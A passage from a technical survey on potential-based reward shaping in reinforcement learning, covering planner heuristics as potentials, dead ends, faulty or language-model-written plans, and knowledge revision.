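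To check this without discounting, let the task's reward be −1 per action and let Φ = −h_FF. Each action then earns −1 plus the amount by which h_FF falls. The best route earns −1, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of −1. If the robot goes back to A after the first flag and has to return for the second, it takes six actions and earns −3, which is lower by 2, the number of wasted actions. The totals for the two routes are −2 and −4 with h_max, and 0 and −2 with h_add, so the difference is still 2.

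The errors do change how much the agent can learn from a single action. Suppose the robot could also switch on a lamp in room A, which does nothing for the goal. With h_FF, switching on the lamp and moving to B both earn −1, so the agent has to learn from later rewards which one helps. With h_add, moving to B earns 0 and switching on the lamp earns −1, so trying each once is enough to tell.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measures the effect of a crude estimate in a similar case. On a 9 by 9 grid, an agent that sees only a 7 by 7 area has to cross a line of lava through a single opening. One potential uses the straight-line distance to the goal, which is the distance in a relaxed problem without obstacles. The other uses the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Each setting had ten runs of three million steps.

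| Potential | Average success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% |
| Straight-line distance | 45% | 61% |
| Shortest path | 84% | 93% |

The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping could easily be due to chance, but the advantage of the shortest-path potential over the straight-line potential is clearer (p = 0.014). Agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening, and only the shortest-path potential leads agents there.

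### Discounting the heuristic

Gehring and colleagues used h_add and h_FF as shaping potentials when training a neural network. Their agent acts directly on symbolic states, one STRIPS action at a time, so it needs no abstraction map, and its potential doesn't stay constant over many steps inside a room. Each action has a reward of −1.

They point out two problems with setting Φ = −h. One is that the heuristic can be infinite, which breaks the arithmetic of training a network. The other is that planners add up costs without discounting, whereas the agent's values are discounted. If the true remaining cost is h*, the optimal value is

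V* = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(h*−1)) = −(1 − γ^h*)/(1 − γ)

For a goal 20 actions away and γ = 0.9, this value is −8.78. A perfect heuristic would give a potential of −20, so the agent would still have to learn a correction of 11.22, which is larger in magnitude than the value.

With Φ = −h, the agent can also earn a positive reward without making progress. An action that leaves h unchanged earns −1 + (1 − γ)h, which is +1 when γ = 0.9 and h = 20. Later shaping rewards offset this gain, but a learner may take a long time to discover that.

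*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes runs in which this seemed to happen. In an easier grid, with walls instead of lava and a 5-by-5 view, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential moved in loops and never learned, while all ten agents without shaping succeeded. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time yielded more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. But when the experimenters shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause is unclear.

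Gehring and colleagues' solution is to discount the heuristic in the same way as the rewards:

Φ = −(1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ)

Now an action that lowers h by 1 earns a total reward of 0, and an action that leaves h unchanged earns −γ^h, which is negative. If the heuristic is perfect, the potential equals the optimal value, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

The sum printed in the paper runs from γ¹ to γ^h, so it equals γ times the closed form next to it. For h = 4 and γ = 0.9, the printed sum is 3.10 and the closed form is 3.44. The closed form is correct because it equals the sum from γ⁰ to γ^(h−1), and the paper's definition of value doesn't discount the first reward. A program that used the printed sum would still have a valid potential, but a perfect heuristic would no longer match the optimal value.

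In the experiments, this correction made almost no difference to ordinary states. According to the appendix, Gehring and colleagues used γ = 0.999999 and stopped each training episode after 40 actions. For h = 40, the discounted and undiscounted heuristics differ by less than 0.001. The formula mattered mainly because it gives a finite value when h is infinite.

### Learning only the correction

Under potential-based shaping, the original value of a state is its shaped value plus its potential. The network therefore learns only the shaped value V̂, called the residual, and the program adds the heuristic back:

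V(s) = V̂(s) + Φ(s)

While the residual is still small, the agent roughly follows the heuristic. Because it has the domain model, it can also compute the next state for each available action and look up that state's potential before choosing. This gives it an advantage over the SARSA agent in the four rooms, whose estimates for all actions in a room started out equal.

The network is a Neural Logic Machine, which takes as input the truth values of facts, arranged by the objects they involve. It applies the same weights to every combination of objects, so a network trained on problems with a few blocks can run on problems with 50.

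After training, the network guides a greedy best-first search, which keeps a list of the states it has found and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated remaining cost, here −V(s). The experiments therefore compare the plain heuristic with the heuristic plus a learned correction. The policy-invariance theorem guarantees nothing about that comparison, because it concerns the best policy for the training task and not how well a network's estimates carry over to larger problems.

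Even during training, the target isn't quite the optimal value, because it is an average over a policy that favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. Such a policy needs more than h* actions on average, so the network would still have to learn a correction even if the heuristic were perfect.

### Results in eight domains

Gehring and colleagues tested the method in eight domains, mostly from the International Planning Competition. For each setting, they trained 20 networks with different random seeds for 50,000 steps each, using 195 to 500 small problems per domain. They then ran the search on 250 to 700 new problems, most of them much larger, evaluating at most 100,000 states per problem. In blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the training problems had 2 to 6 blocks and the test problems had 10 to 50.

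Coverage is the number of test problems solved. The table gives the average over the 20 networks wherever learning was involved.

| Domain (test problems) | Learned, no shaping | h_add alone | Learned with h_add | h_FF alone | Learned with h_FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (250) | 73.1 | 126 | 186.6 | 87 | 104 |
| Ferry (250) | 40.4 | 138 | 233.9 | 250 | 250 |
| Gripper (250) | 47.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
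| Logistics (250) | 0 | 106 | 54.1 | 243 | 79.8 |
| Miconic (442) | 143.3 | 442 | 442 | 442 | 440.8 |
| Parking (700) | 0.9 | 607 | 619 | 700 | 696.9 |
| Satellite (250) | 26.5 | 249 | 233.3 | 222 | 163.2 |
| Visitall (252) | 207.6 | 252 | 251.9 | 252 | 252 |

In every domain, networks trained with heuristic-based shaping solved more problems than networks trained without it, often several times as many.

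It is less certain whether learning improved on the heuristic. It did in blocksworld with both heuristics and in ferry with h_add. Gehring and colleagues also count parking as an improvement, but the gain of 12 problems with h_add is smaller than its standard error of 32.4. In several other domains the plain heuristic already solved every problem, so learning could not increase coverage.

In logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, learning made the search much worse. Coverage fell from 106 to 54.1 with h_add and from 243 to 79.8 with h_FF. The best of the 20 networks trained with h_FF solved only 189 problems. Coverage fell less in Satellite.

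A shortage of successful episodes doesn't explain this. The next table gives the average number of goals the agent reached during training.

| Domain | No shaping | h_add | h_FF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 362 | 527 | 621 |
| Ferry | 516 | 976 | 949 |
| Gripper | 275 | 673 | 600 |
| Logistics | 93 | 502 | 488 |
| Miconic | 542 | 708 | 722 |
| Parking | 400 | 809 | 814 |
| Satellite | 212 | 658 | 654 |
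| Visitall | 211 | 198 | 350 |

Shaping increased the number of goals more than fivefold in logistics, the largest factor of any domain. The agent succeeded on the small training problems, which had 5 to 13 objects, but the correction it learned there misdirected the search on the test problems, which had 32 to 96.

The size of the network may also have contributed. To save memory, Gehring and colleagues used four layers in logistics and satellite, the two domains where coverage fell most, and six everywhere else. They didn't run the other domains with four layers, so the effect of the smaller network is unknown.

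The learned heuristic looks better when the searches are compared by how many states they evaluated. With h_FF, it needed fewer evaluations than the plain heuristic on 167 logistics problems and more on 77. But this comparison favours the learned version because it uses the best of the 20 networks, selected by total evaluations in that domain. A user who trains one network should expect results closer to the averages.

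With the same search, both shaped versions solved more problems than an earlier learned heuristic by Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2019) in seven of the eight domains, all except blocksworld. That heuristic did much better with a search that looks several actions ahead, solving all 250 blocksworld problems. Some of the differences between published methods may therefore come from the search rather than from what the network learned.

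### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach the goal. Gehring and colleagues use the term for a state with no available actions, and their program restarts the environment when the agent enters one. The heuristic is infinite there, so γ^h is zero and the potential is −1/(1 − γ), or −10 for γ = 0.9.

The dead end's nonzero potential breaks the rule that a terminal state must have a potential of zero. The goal satisfies the rule, because h is zero there. Breaking the rule at the dead end is an advantage in this task. A reward of −1 per action can make it optimal to end the episode in a dead end instead of walking to a distant goal, as with the pit in the earlier example, and a terminal potential of zero would preserve that policy.

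With a potential of −10, an agent that enters a dead end after n actions gets

−(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿ/(1 − γ) = −1/(1 − γ)

apart from the constant that depends on the starting state. The result is −10 whatever n is. An agent that keeps acting forever without reaching the goal also gets −10, so ending in a dead end is exactly as bad as never arriving. Reaching the goal is always better, however long it takes.

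The potential therefore changes the optimal policy of the task as programmed, but it preserves the optimal policy of a more sensible task, in which a dead end isn't terminal and an agent stuck there receives −1 per step forever. After shaping, each of those steps would earn −1 − 9 + 10 = 0, so the program can end the episode at the dead end without changing the shaped return.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) explains why the size of the dead-end penalty matters when actions have uncertain results. If the penalty is infinite and no policy is certain to avoid dead ends, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the agent can't compare them. With a finite penalty and no discounting, a state that almost certainly leads to a dead end can look worse than the dead end itself. A penalty of 1/(1 − γ) avoids both problems, because no discounted sum of action costs can exceed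 it. But it makes the agent's caution depend on γ. At γ = 0.999999 the penalty is a million, so an agent would accept about 1,000 extra actions to reduce the risk of a dead end by 0.1 percentage points.

With a correct domain model, delete relaxation never marks a solvable state as a dead end, since every real plan is also a relaxed plan. It also marks every state with no available action as a dead end, because the relaxed planner can't act there either. But it can miss a dead end in which the agent can still act. Suppose each move in the two-flag task uses one of three battery charges. The robot goes to B, takes one flag and returns to A. It has one charge left and needs two moves, so the task is now impossible. The relaxed planner never uses up the charge, so h_FF is 2. The potential is then −1.9 instead of −10, and the agent has to learn the remaining −8.1 from experience.

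If the domain model lacks an action, the heuristic can be infinite in a state from which the agent can reach the goal. The false potential would then discourage the agent, as Φ(C) = −100 did in the four rooms, but with a penalty of nearly a million at γ = 0.999999.

The lava grid has the opposite problem. Its potentials are negative distances, but the terminal rule requires a potential of zero in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earns about +0.5 in shaping reward with the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. During the first 500,000 training steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in the lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. A lower potential in the lava would remove this incentive but would also add a penalty for dying that the task doesn't have.

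### Later work on learned corrections

The closest successor is *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* by Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025). They train a network to correct h_FF for temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. They note that learning such a correction is equivalent to learning with a shaping reward.

In one version of their method, each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so −h is already on the right scale. This works because their search space is a tree, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, and the program cuts each episode off at a fixed depth. In classical planning, an agent can revisit the same states forever, which is why Gehring and colleagues needed a γ below 1.

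Without discounting, dead ends need a separate penalty. Brugnara and colleagues set it to the maximum episode length, which is 200, 150 or 100 depending on the domain. Its purpose is the same as that of 1/(1 − γ), to make a dead end at least as bad as the longest successful episode.

The experiments covered three domains with 575 to 725 problems each. Learning a correction to h_FF generally worked better than learning the whole value from scratch, and it needed far fewer episodes. The experiments also used h_FF to estimate the future value of the last state when an episode hit the depth limit. This helped in many cases, though not decisively.

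Their search also has a safeguard that might have helped in logistics. It keeps two lists of states, one ordered by the learned values and the other by h_FF combined with the cost so far, and alternates between them. Half of the search therefore still follows the original heuristic when the learned values are misleading. Using two lists consistently improved results in two of the three domains but made them worse in the third, Kitting, where robots collect parts in a warehouse. In Kitting, h_FF is weak on its own, and search using only the learned values already solved nearly every problem.

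*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) deals with sparse rewards in planning by changing the goal instead of the reward. It uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed episode as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve. It describes heuristic shaping as a separate technique that one could combine with its own.

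## How badly does a wrong plan slow learning?

The policy-invariance theorem holds for any potential, including one built from a faulty plan. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* states that a poor potential "can only slow learning", which is true of an agent that trains forever and never stops trying every action. But an agent with a limited number of episodes can end up with a bad policy, and one that explores too little may never reach the goal.

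### A blocked door

Suppose a wall now blocks the door between B and C in the four rooms, but the domain model still contains MOVE(B, C). The model also omits the hallway H, which is open. The planner returns A→B→C→G as before, so the potentials of A, B and C are still 0, 2 and 4. An agent that tries the blocked door stays in B.

The best policy in B is to go back to A and take the hallway. But going back gives a shaping reward of 0 − 2 = −2, while trying the door gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The table shows a SARSA agent's estimates after it makes each move once, with all estimates starting at zero and a step size of 0.1.

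| Move | Shaping reward | Estimate after one try | Correct value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1.8 | 0.18 | 7.29 |
| A→H | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B→A | −2 | −0.18 | 6.1 |
| B, blocked door | −0.2 | −0.02 | 5.29 |

In both rooms, the early estimates favour the wrong move. An agent that always takes the move with the higher estimate will try the blocked door about nine more times on its next visit to B before going back looks better. With γ = 0.99, it would try about 94 more times, because staying in B then loses only 0.02 per move.

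When the agent returns to A, it still prefers B to the hallway. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it behaves like an agent without shaping whose estimates in B start at 2. This task has no negative rewards, so that agent's estimate for moving from A to B can shrink towards zero but never reach it. The estimate for the hallway stays at zero until the agent goes through it. A learner that never moves at random would therefore go back and forth between A and B forever.

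Random moves eventually get the agent to the goal, but slowly. If one move in ten is random, the agent enters the hallway on one in twenty visits to A. Starting from A, it then needs at least 40 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time, even if it never waits in B. If one move in a hundred is random, it needs at least 400. An agent without shaping has no preference between the moves and needs only five on average.

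The theorem guarantees only that the last column of the table ranks the moves correctly. SARSA reaches those values if the agent keeps trying every move in every room and gradually stops choosing at random, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Many training programs also reduce the share of random moves on a fixed schedule, so if the false plan keeps the agent away from the hallway in early episodes, the agent has fewer chances to find it later.

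A neural network adds another difficulty because correcting one value estimate also changes others. The network has to learn the task's own values minus the potential, so each false jump in the potential becomes a jump in the values it must represent. Even an accurate potential can fail with a neural network, as the shortest-path potential sometimes did in the easier version of the lava grid.

### Four faulty plans in the flag maze

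Grzes and Kudenko tested four kinds of plan error in 2008, using the same maze and learners as in their tests with a correct plan. They compared each learner's return with the return from following the faulty plan. An agent can beat that return only by finding something the planner missed.

| Error | What the planner got wrong | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan too long | Unaware of a door between rooms E and B | No apparent harm | No apparent harm |
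| Impossible transition | Assumed a door between E and B that didn't exist | "Destructive" | Close to the optimum |
| Missing goal condition | Not told about flag B | Did not beat the plan | Beat it with plan-based shaping only |
| Wrong order | Collected the flags in an order that needs more walking | Did not beat the plan | Beat it with the plan and flag count combined only |

The extra door did no harm because it led to a later step of the plan. Room E has a potential of 6 once the agent holds flags C, E and F, and room B has a potential of 9. Walking through the new door earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, about three times as much as an ordinary plan step. The potential depends only on the state, so the agent isn't penalized for skipping the steps in between.

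The 2008 result involves a favourable kind of shortcut, so it doesn't show that agents would find one like the hallway in the four rooms as easily. That hallway bypasses the plan and leads to the goal, so entering it earns no shaping reward, while the first step of the longer planned route earns 1.8.

The reason the impossible door ruined SARSA's learning is less clear. Under Grzes and Kudenko's rule for states outside the plan, the agent is penalized no more for leaving room E than for waiting there. If the rest of the plan stayed the same, every move from room E through room C and hall B to room B would earn −0.06, whichever way the agent walked. The correct plan gives two intermediate rewards along that route. SARSA may have failed because it lost this guidance while the easy route with only flag D remained available. DynaQ depends less on such guidance because of its simulated updates,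 and it did better with the faulty plan than with the flag count or no shaping.

A room outside the plan is also easier to enter than an earlier room in the plan. In the four rooms, A is a plan state with a potential of 0, so the same rule would not remove the penalty for going back from the blocked door.

When the planner has no information about flag B, no state in its plan contains taken(flagB). An agent that picks up this flag leaves the plan for the rest of the episode, because no action puts a flag back. Taking the flag has no penalty, and the agent keeps the potential it has, but collecting the remaining flags no longer raises it. DynaQ with plan-based shaping still learned to do better than the five-flag plan. Oddly, DynaQ with the combined potential did not, even though the flag count in that potential includes flag B. Grzes and Kudenko don't explain this.

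The fourth test merged the two halls and had the plan collect the flags in the order B, A, C, E, F, D. With the original plan's doors, this order takes 15 actions, as does the original order C, E, F, B, A, D, so a planner that counts actions would rate the two orders equally even if one needs less walking.

The potential nevertheless strongly favours the order in the plan. An agent that collects C, E, F, B and A in that order is outside the plan from the first room onwards, so its potential stays at 0 until it returns to the hall with five flags. There it rejoins the plan, and its potential jumps to 13. The flag count rewards each flag along the way, which would explain why only the combined potential helped DynaQ find a better order.

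These experiments cover one maze with one example of each error, and for most of them Grzes and Kudenko give a verbal summary instead of figures. "Destructive", for instance, could mean one flag or three. They conclude that learners performed best with plan-based shaping even when the plan was faulty, but this depends on how poorly the learner does without shaping. SARSA without shaping never collected more than one flag, so even a plan for five flags can help it a lot.

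### Faults in the abstraction map or the reward

Grzes and Kudenko distinguish between the mapping from cells to symbolic states and the planner's knowledge of doors and flags. They tested faulty plans with a correct mapping.

The theorem covers a wrong map if the map makes the same mistake every time. For example, a map that always labels room A as room C gives A a potential of 4. The first move to B then earns 1.8 − 4 = −2.2, which discourages the move, but the optimal policy stays the same because each state still has a fixed potential.

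A map that assigns different symbolic states to the same state can do more harm. With the door to C open again, suppose a camera always identifies room B as C when the agent enters and as B when it leaves. The agent receives 0.9 × 4 on arrival but loses only 2 on departure. This adds 1.8 to the return of the planned route, twice the amount that route needs to overtake the hallway. As with a changing potential, the remedy is to store the value used on arrival and subtract it on departure.

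Mistakes in the task's own reward are a separate problem, and a correct plan can't fix them, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer wrote. If the reward in the flag maze left out flag B, a correct plan for all six flags might lead the agent to collect flag B early in training, but the optimal policy would still skip it whenever fetching it takes extra moves.

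### Plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan from a task description, so the designer does not have to write a domain model. But nothing ensures that the plan works, which makes language models a new source of faulty advice.

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B) for plans in small grid worlds. In three of the tasks, the models had to list individual moves such as turning left. Without help, they produced a valid plan in only two of the 12 combinations of model and task, both in an empty room. With a verifier, a program that rejects impossible actions and prompts the model to choose again, they succeeded in eight, according to the paper's results table.

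In three longer tasks, the models received a description in PDDL and had to list subgoals such as picking up a key. The table shows the average share of subgoals reached over three runs for the two models with complete results.

| Task | Claude Haiku alone | Claude Haiku with verifier | Llama 3 alone | Llama 3 with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 100% | 47% | 73% | 20% |
| Mario | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
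| Minecraft | 100% | 75% | 67% | 50% |

The verifier never helped here and usually made the plans worse. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some language models find it easier to write a whole plan at once than to choose one action at a time, as the verifier requires. The verifier also needs a domain model to recognise impossible actions, and a STRIPS planner could use that same model to find the plan. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that language models are useful in a wider range of domains.

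They then used the plans for shaping and describe the method as potential-based. For PPO and A2C, two learning algorithms that use neural networks, the shaping reward had the form

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ

These terms cancel under discounting, apart from what remains at the end of the episode. For the subgoal plans, however, the printed formula is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no γ, while the Q-learning agent used γ = 0.99. The potential counts the subgoals achieved, so the formula adds a bonus of 1 for each. This bonus probably did little harm, because every solution to these tasks needs the same subgoals, but the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't cover it.

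In the tasks with individual moves, shaping with a complete plan helped most in DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. It made no difference in the empty room, and incomplete plans didn't help in any of these tasks. In the longer tasks, even a plan with only one of the four or five subgoals made Q-learning faster, although complete plans were much better. That one subgoal was correct, so this result doesn't show how the agents would learn from a plan with false information, such as a door that doesn't exist.

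### Generated rewards and subgoals since 2024

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports clearer damage, with shaping rewards that are explicitly not potential-based. A small language model wrote each reward function as code, and a PPO agent trained with it for 3,000 episodes. The table gives the success rate over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | One generated reward function |
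|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% |
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% |

The generated rewards helped where the agent otherwise rarely succeeded, but hurt learning in three tasks where it could already learn something without them. Results also varied widely. In the larger DoorKey task, the standard deviation was 47.3 percentage points, so most runs either nearly solved the task or failed almost completely. The paper attributes most of this variation to differences between the generated functions rather than to chance in training.

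One failed reward function for that task gave the agent 0.02 for each forward step. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards for forward steps can total up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. This reward function had probably changed the optimal policy, so longer training would not have fixed the problem. For the other failures, the success rates alone are not enough to tell whether the optimal policy changed or learning was just slow.

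*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* aims to rule out the first possibility by using a language model's scores as a potential. To test the underlying plans, the experimenters had Qwen-2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, write plans for 20 grid tasks. On average, the plans included 54.8% of the correct subgoals and 5.3 unnecessary ones. The grading counted shared words, so a correct subgoal could be marked wrong if it was worded differently.

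They also trained agents on a DoorKey task, but without the shaping reward, because querying the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their computer. The agents received only the current subgoal as an extra input. They succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO, but with three short runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance. In all three runs, the program never advanced past the first subgoal, because it searched for phrases such as "unlock the door" and the language model had written instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall". This failure of the abstraction map would have made even a perfect plan useless.

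There is also a mistake in the method's formula, which is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where g is the current subgoal. When the agent completes g, the program switches to the next subgoal g′ and on the following move subtracts Φ(s′, g′), although it had added γΦ(s′, g). The two terms no longer cancel. If a completed subgoal scores c and a new one starts at zero, the agent keeps an ordinary subgoal bonus of γc each time. In the four rooms with the door to C open, the bonuses for reaching B and C add 1.71c to the planned route, which overtakes the hallway once c exceeds 0.53. Using γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g) would restore the cancellation. The paper's numerical check doesn't reveal the fault because its example has no change of subgoal.

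Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, used potential-based shaping in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded moves. A language model divides the task into K ordered stages and writes a function that assigns each state to one of them. The potential after t moves is

Φ = −(t/T)(1/k)

where k is the current stage and T is the maximum length of an episode. The penalty grows with time but is smaller in later stages. Gu and colleagues prove that a move into a later stage earns a higher immediate reward than a move that makes no progress, provided neither reaches the goal. But this holds for whatever stages the language model writes, so a move into a false stage receives the same encouragement.

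One offline method reportedly achieves higher success rates than other offline methods on four navigation tasks, and competitive results even when its subgoal sequences are partly wrong. This is the closest to a direct test of faulty language-model plans in potential-based shaping. However, an offline agent learns from moves that are already recorded, so a wrong plan can't make it waste training on a blocked door. The results therefore give little evidence of how a wrong plan affects an agent that has to explore.

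*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses no plan. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and chooses the more promising one, and a second model learns a potential from these choices. The paper reports faster learning and greater robustness to reward hacking.

The most systematic test of bad advice gives the agent initial value estimates instead of shaping rewards. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a language model write a complete set of rules for a task with eight skills, in which the agent unlocks a door and fetches a box from the next room. They then replaced one or two of the skills, such as finding the key, with random actions. A program ran an imitation of these rules and estimated the value of each situation from the returns. The learning agent started with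 each situation's value as its estimate for every action there. If the agent stored its estimates in a table, this would be equivalent to using the values as a shaping potential.

Kadkol and Wong found that the agent still learned faster with the damaged advice than with none, but two features of the experiment made this easier. The agent also followed the rules directly for some exploratory moves, so the starting estimates may not account for all of the speedup. And those estimates came from trying the rules in the real environment, where a door that doesn't exist can't produce reward. A potential computed from a false domain model hasn't been checked this way.

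## Can the agent detect and correct a faulty plan?

In the experiments with faulty plans so far, the agent kept the same plan throughout training, however often it failed at the same step. Those failures are evidence that the domain model is wrong. Efthymiadis and colleagues use them to correct the model during training, then run the planner again and shape the reward with the new plan. They call this knowledge revision.

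### Finding a flag that isn't there

Their maze follows the 2008 one, except that the agent moves in four directions and picks up a flag automatically when it enters the right cell. The goal gives a reward of 100 per flag. The plan relies on facts such as flag_in(flagC, roomC), which the method checks as follows:

1. At the end of each episode, the program updates a confidence value for each flag. This is the number of episodes in which the agent found the flag, divided by the number in which it didn't.
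2. If the value is below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking.
3. When the agent next enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and searches the room.
4. If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the confidence value and learning resumes. If the search fails, the program deletes the flag from the domain model.
5. After the episode, the planner computes a new plan and the program numbers its states.

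The ratio divides successes by failures, not by all episodes, so 0.3 means the agent finds the flag in three of every 13 episodes, or 23%.

The search is depth-first. The agent keeps trying new moves until it reaches a cell where it has tried them all, then jumps back to the most recent cell with an untried move. It can jump because the maze is a simulation. Each move or jump takes one time step, so the results include the time spent searching. Searching a room of 6 by 6 cells can take 144 moves, plus the jumps. The agent doesn't update its Q-values during the search because the search moves would distort them.

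In the paper's example, the maze contains only flag A, in room A, but the domain model also lists a flag C in room C. The plan therefore sends the agent to room C first, then to room A, and then to room D, where the goal is. The table shows the potentials as plan step numbers. A state outside the plan keeps the potential of the last plan state the agent visited, which is hall A in this example.

| Agent's situation | Faulty plan | Corrected plan |
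|---|---|---|
| Hall A, no flag | 0 | 0 |
| Hall B, no flag | 1 | 0 |
| Room C, no flag | 2 | 0 |
| Room A, no flag | 0 | 1 |
| Room A, flag A | 0 | 2 |
| Hall A, flag A | 0 | 3 |
| Room D, flag A | 0 | 4 |

The faulty plan encourages the agent to walk to room C and penalizes it for leaving, while the agent earns nothing for taking the useful route. After the first episode, flag C has a confidence of 0. On its next visit to room C, the agent searches the room and finds nothing, so the program deletes the flag. The planner's goal of holding flag C must also be removed, or no plan would exist. The new plan has four steps instead of nine.

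Dropping a flag from the planner's goal doesn't change the task's own reward. If a program deleted a real flag by mistake, the agent would lose guidance towards it but would still receive a reward of 100 for bringing it to the goal.

### Results with false flags

Efthymiadis and colleagues added one, two or three non-existent flags to the planner's knowledge. Each agent used Sarsa(λ), as in the bicycle experiments, and trained for 50,000 episodes in each of ten runs. Without revision, the agent remained suboptimal throughout. With revision, after a few hundred episodes it performed as well as an agent with a correct plan. Further runs with up to eight false flags gave similar results.

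For the doctoral thesis *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, Efthymiadis (2014) repeated the comparison with 30 runs per setting and saved every new plan. Revisions began around episode 50, and the domain model was correct by about episode 400. The agent without shaping performed worst, below even the agent shaped by the uncorrected plan.

The thesis also tested the method in the StarCraft task, with plans that included two to five units or buildings that the agent couldn't build. The agent again caught up with a correctly informed one, but it had a correct model only after about 350 of the 500 games, or roughly ten hours of play at the speed of those experiments.

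In the maze, the method never deletes a real flag, because trying every move in a room settles whether the flag is there. This requires that only the agent can change the maze and that the program can reset it to an earlier state. Trying each move once is enough only if the same move always has the same result. For a physical robot, Efthymiadis and colleagues suggest a search guided by its sensors. In large environments, the thesis suggests that it may be better to skip the search and accept that the program will sometimes delete a true fact.

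The tested errors were also easy to repair, because the flags don't depend on each other and deleting one leaves the rest of the plan usable. A false door is harder to repair. In the four rooms with the door from B to C blocked and the hallway missing from the domain model, deleting MOVE(B, C) leaves the planner with no route to G. The designer would then have to choose a potential to use until the agent discovers the hallway. Setting it to zero everywhere would at least remove the penalty for leaving B.

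The method also cannot detect a plan that collects the flags in a wasteful order. Every flag exists, so the agent can complete every step and all the facts pass the check.

### Adding what the planner missed

*Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013) uses a simpler procedure for missing facts. After each episode, the program compares the flags the agent collected with those in the domain model, adds any new flag, and plans again. No search is necessary because the agent has already found the flag.

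In the thesis, the planner's model initially lacked two or three of the flags. Revisions began around episode 100, and the model was complete by about episode 600. The agent then performed about as well as one with a correct plan, as it did when the model contained both false and missing flags. In StarCraft, the plan left out necessary buildings, and the program had corrected it by about game 200.

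But this procedure depends on luck, because the plan gives the agent no reason to look for a flag it doesn't mention. With deletion, by contrast, the plan leads the agent to the room where the false flag should be. The thesis reports 450 cases in which the agent never found everything that was missing, "in a total of 50000 experiments". It is unclear what this total counts, since each setting had 30 runs of 50,000 episodes.

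### What a new plan does to old estimates

A new plan can change the potentials of many states at once. In the maze, the program replans only between episodes, so replanning doesn't change the potentials during an episode. The start is step 0 of every plan and the terminal potential is zero, so the shaping rewards of a complete episode still cancel. A program that replans during an episode must also store the potential it used when the agent arrived in a state.

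However, the agent's Q-values still reflect the old potentials. Suppose the agent in the four rooms has learned the planned route with potentials of 0, 2 and 4. It then walks through the hallway once by chance, and the program adds the hallway to the domain model. The new plan is A→H→G, so H gets a potential of 2, while B and C, now outside the plan, keep A's potential of 0.

| Move | Estimate when the plan changes | Correct value with the new potentials |
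|---|---|---|
| A→B | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| B→C | 7 | 9 |
| C→G | 6 | 10 |
| A→H | 0 | 9 |
| H→G | 1 | 8 |

The estimates for B and C are now too low by 2 and 4. As the agent continues to use the old route, this error spreads back and pulls the estimate for moving from A to B down to about 6.6 before it recovers. The agent keeps choosing B throughout because its estimate for the hallway is still zero. With a step size of 0.1, it takes 36 trips through the hallway, including the first, before the hallway estimate exceeds 8.1, compared with 38 without any plan.

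A new plan therefore does little for an agent that has already settled on a route. It helps more early in training, when the estimates are small and the agent has no strong preference. This may partly explain why revision worked well in the maze, where the program corrected the model within the first few hundred of 50,000 episodes.

When each state has one potential before the change and one after it, Wiewiora's equivalence gives the exact effect of replanning. It is the same as adding Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s) once to all of an unshaped agent's Q-values in state s. A programmer could cancel this shift by adding Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s) to the shaped agent's stored Q-values, but then the new plan would have no influence on the agent.

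### Revising an abstract MDP

A STRIPS plan can't express that an action sometimes fails. If the agent fails to reach a place in one episode and succeeds in the next, the program could keep deleting the same fact and adding it back. In 2015, Efthymiadis and colleagues avoided this by revising the probabilities in an abstract MDP instead. After each episode, the program updates the probability P of every transition between symbolic states:

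P ← P + α(1 − P) if the agent made the transition

P ← P − αP if it didn't

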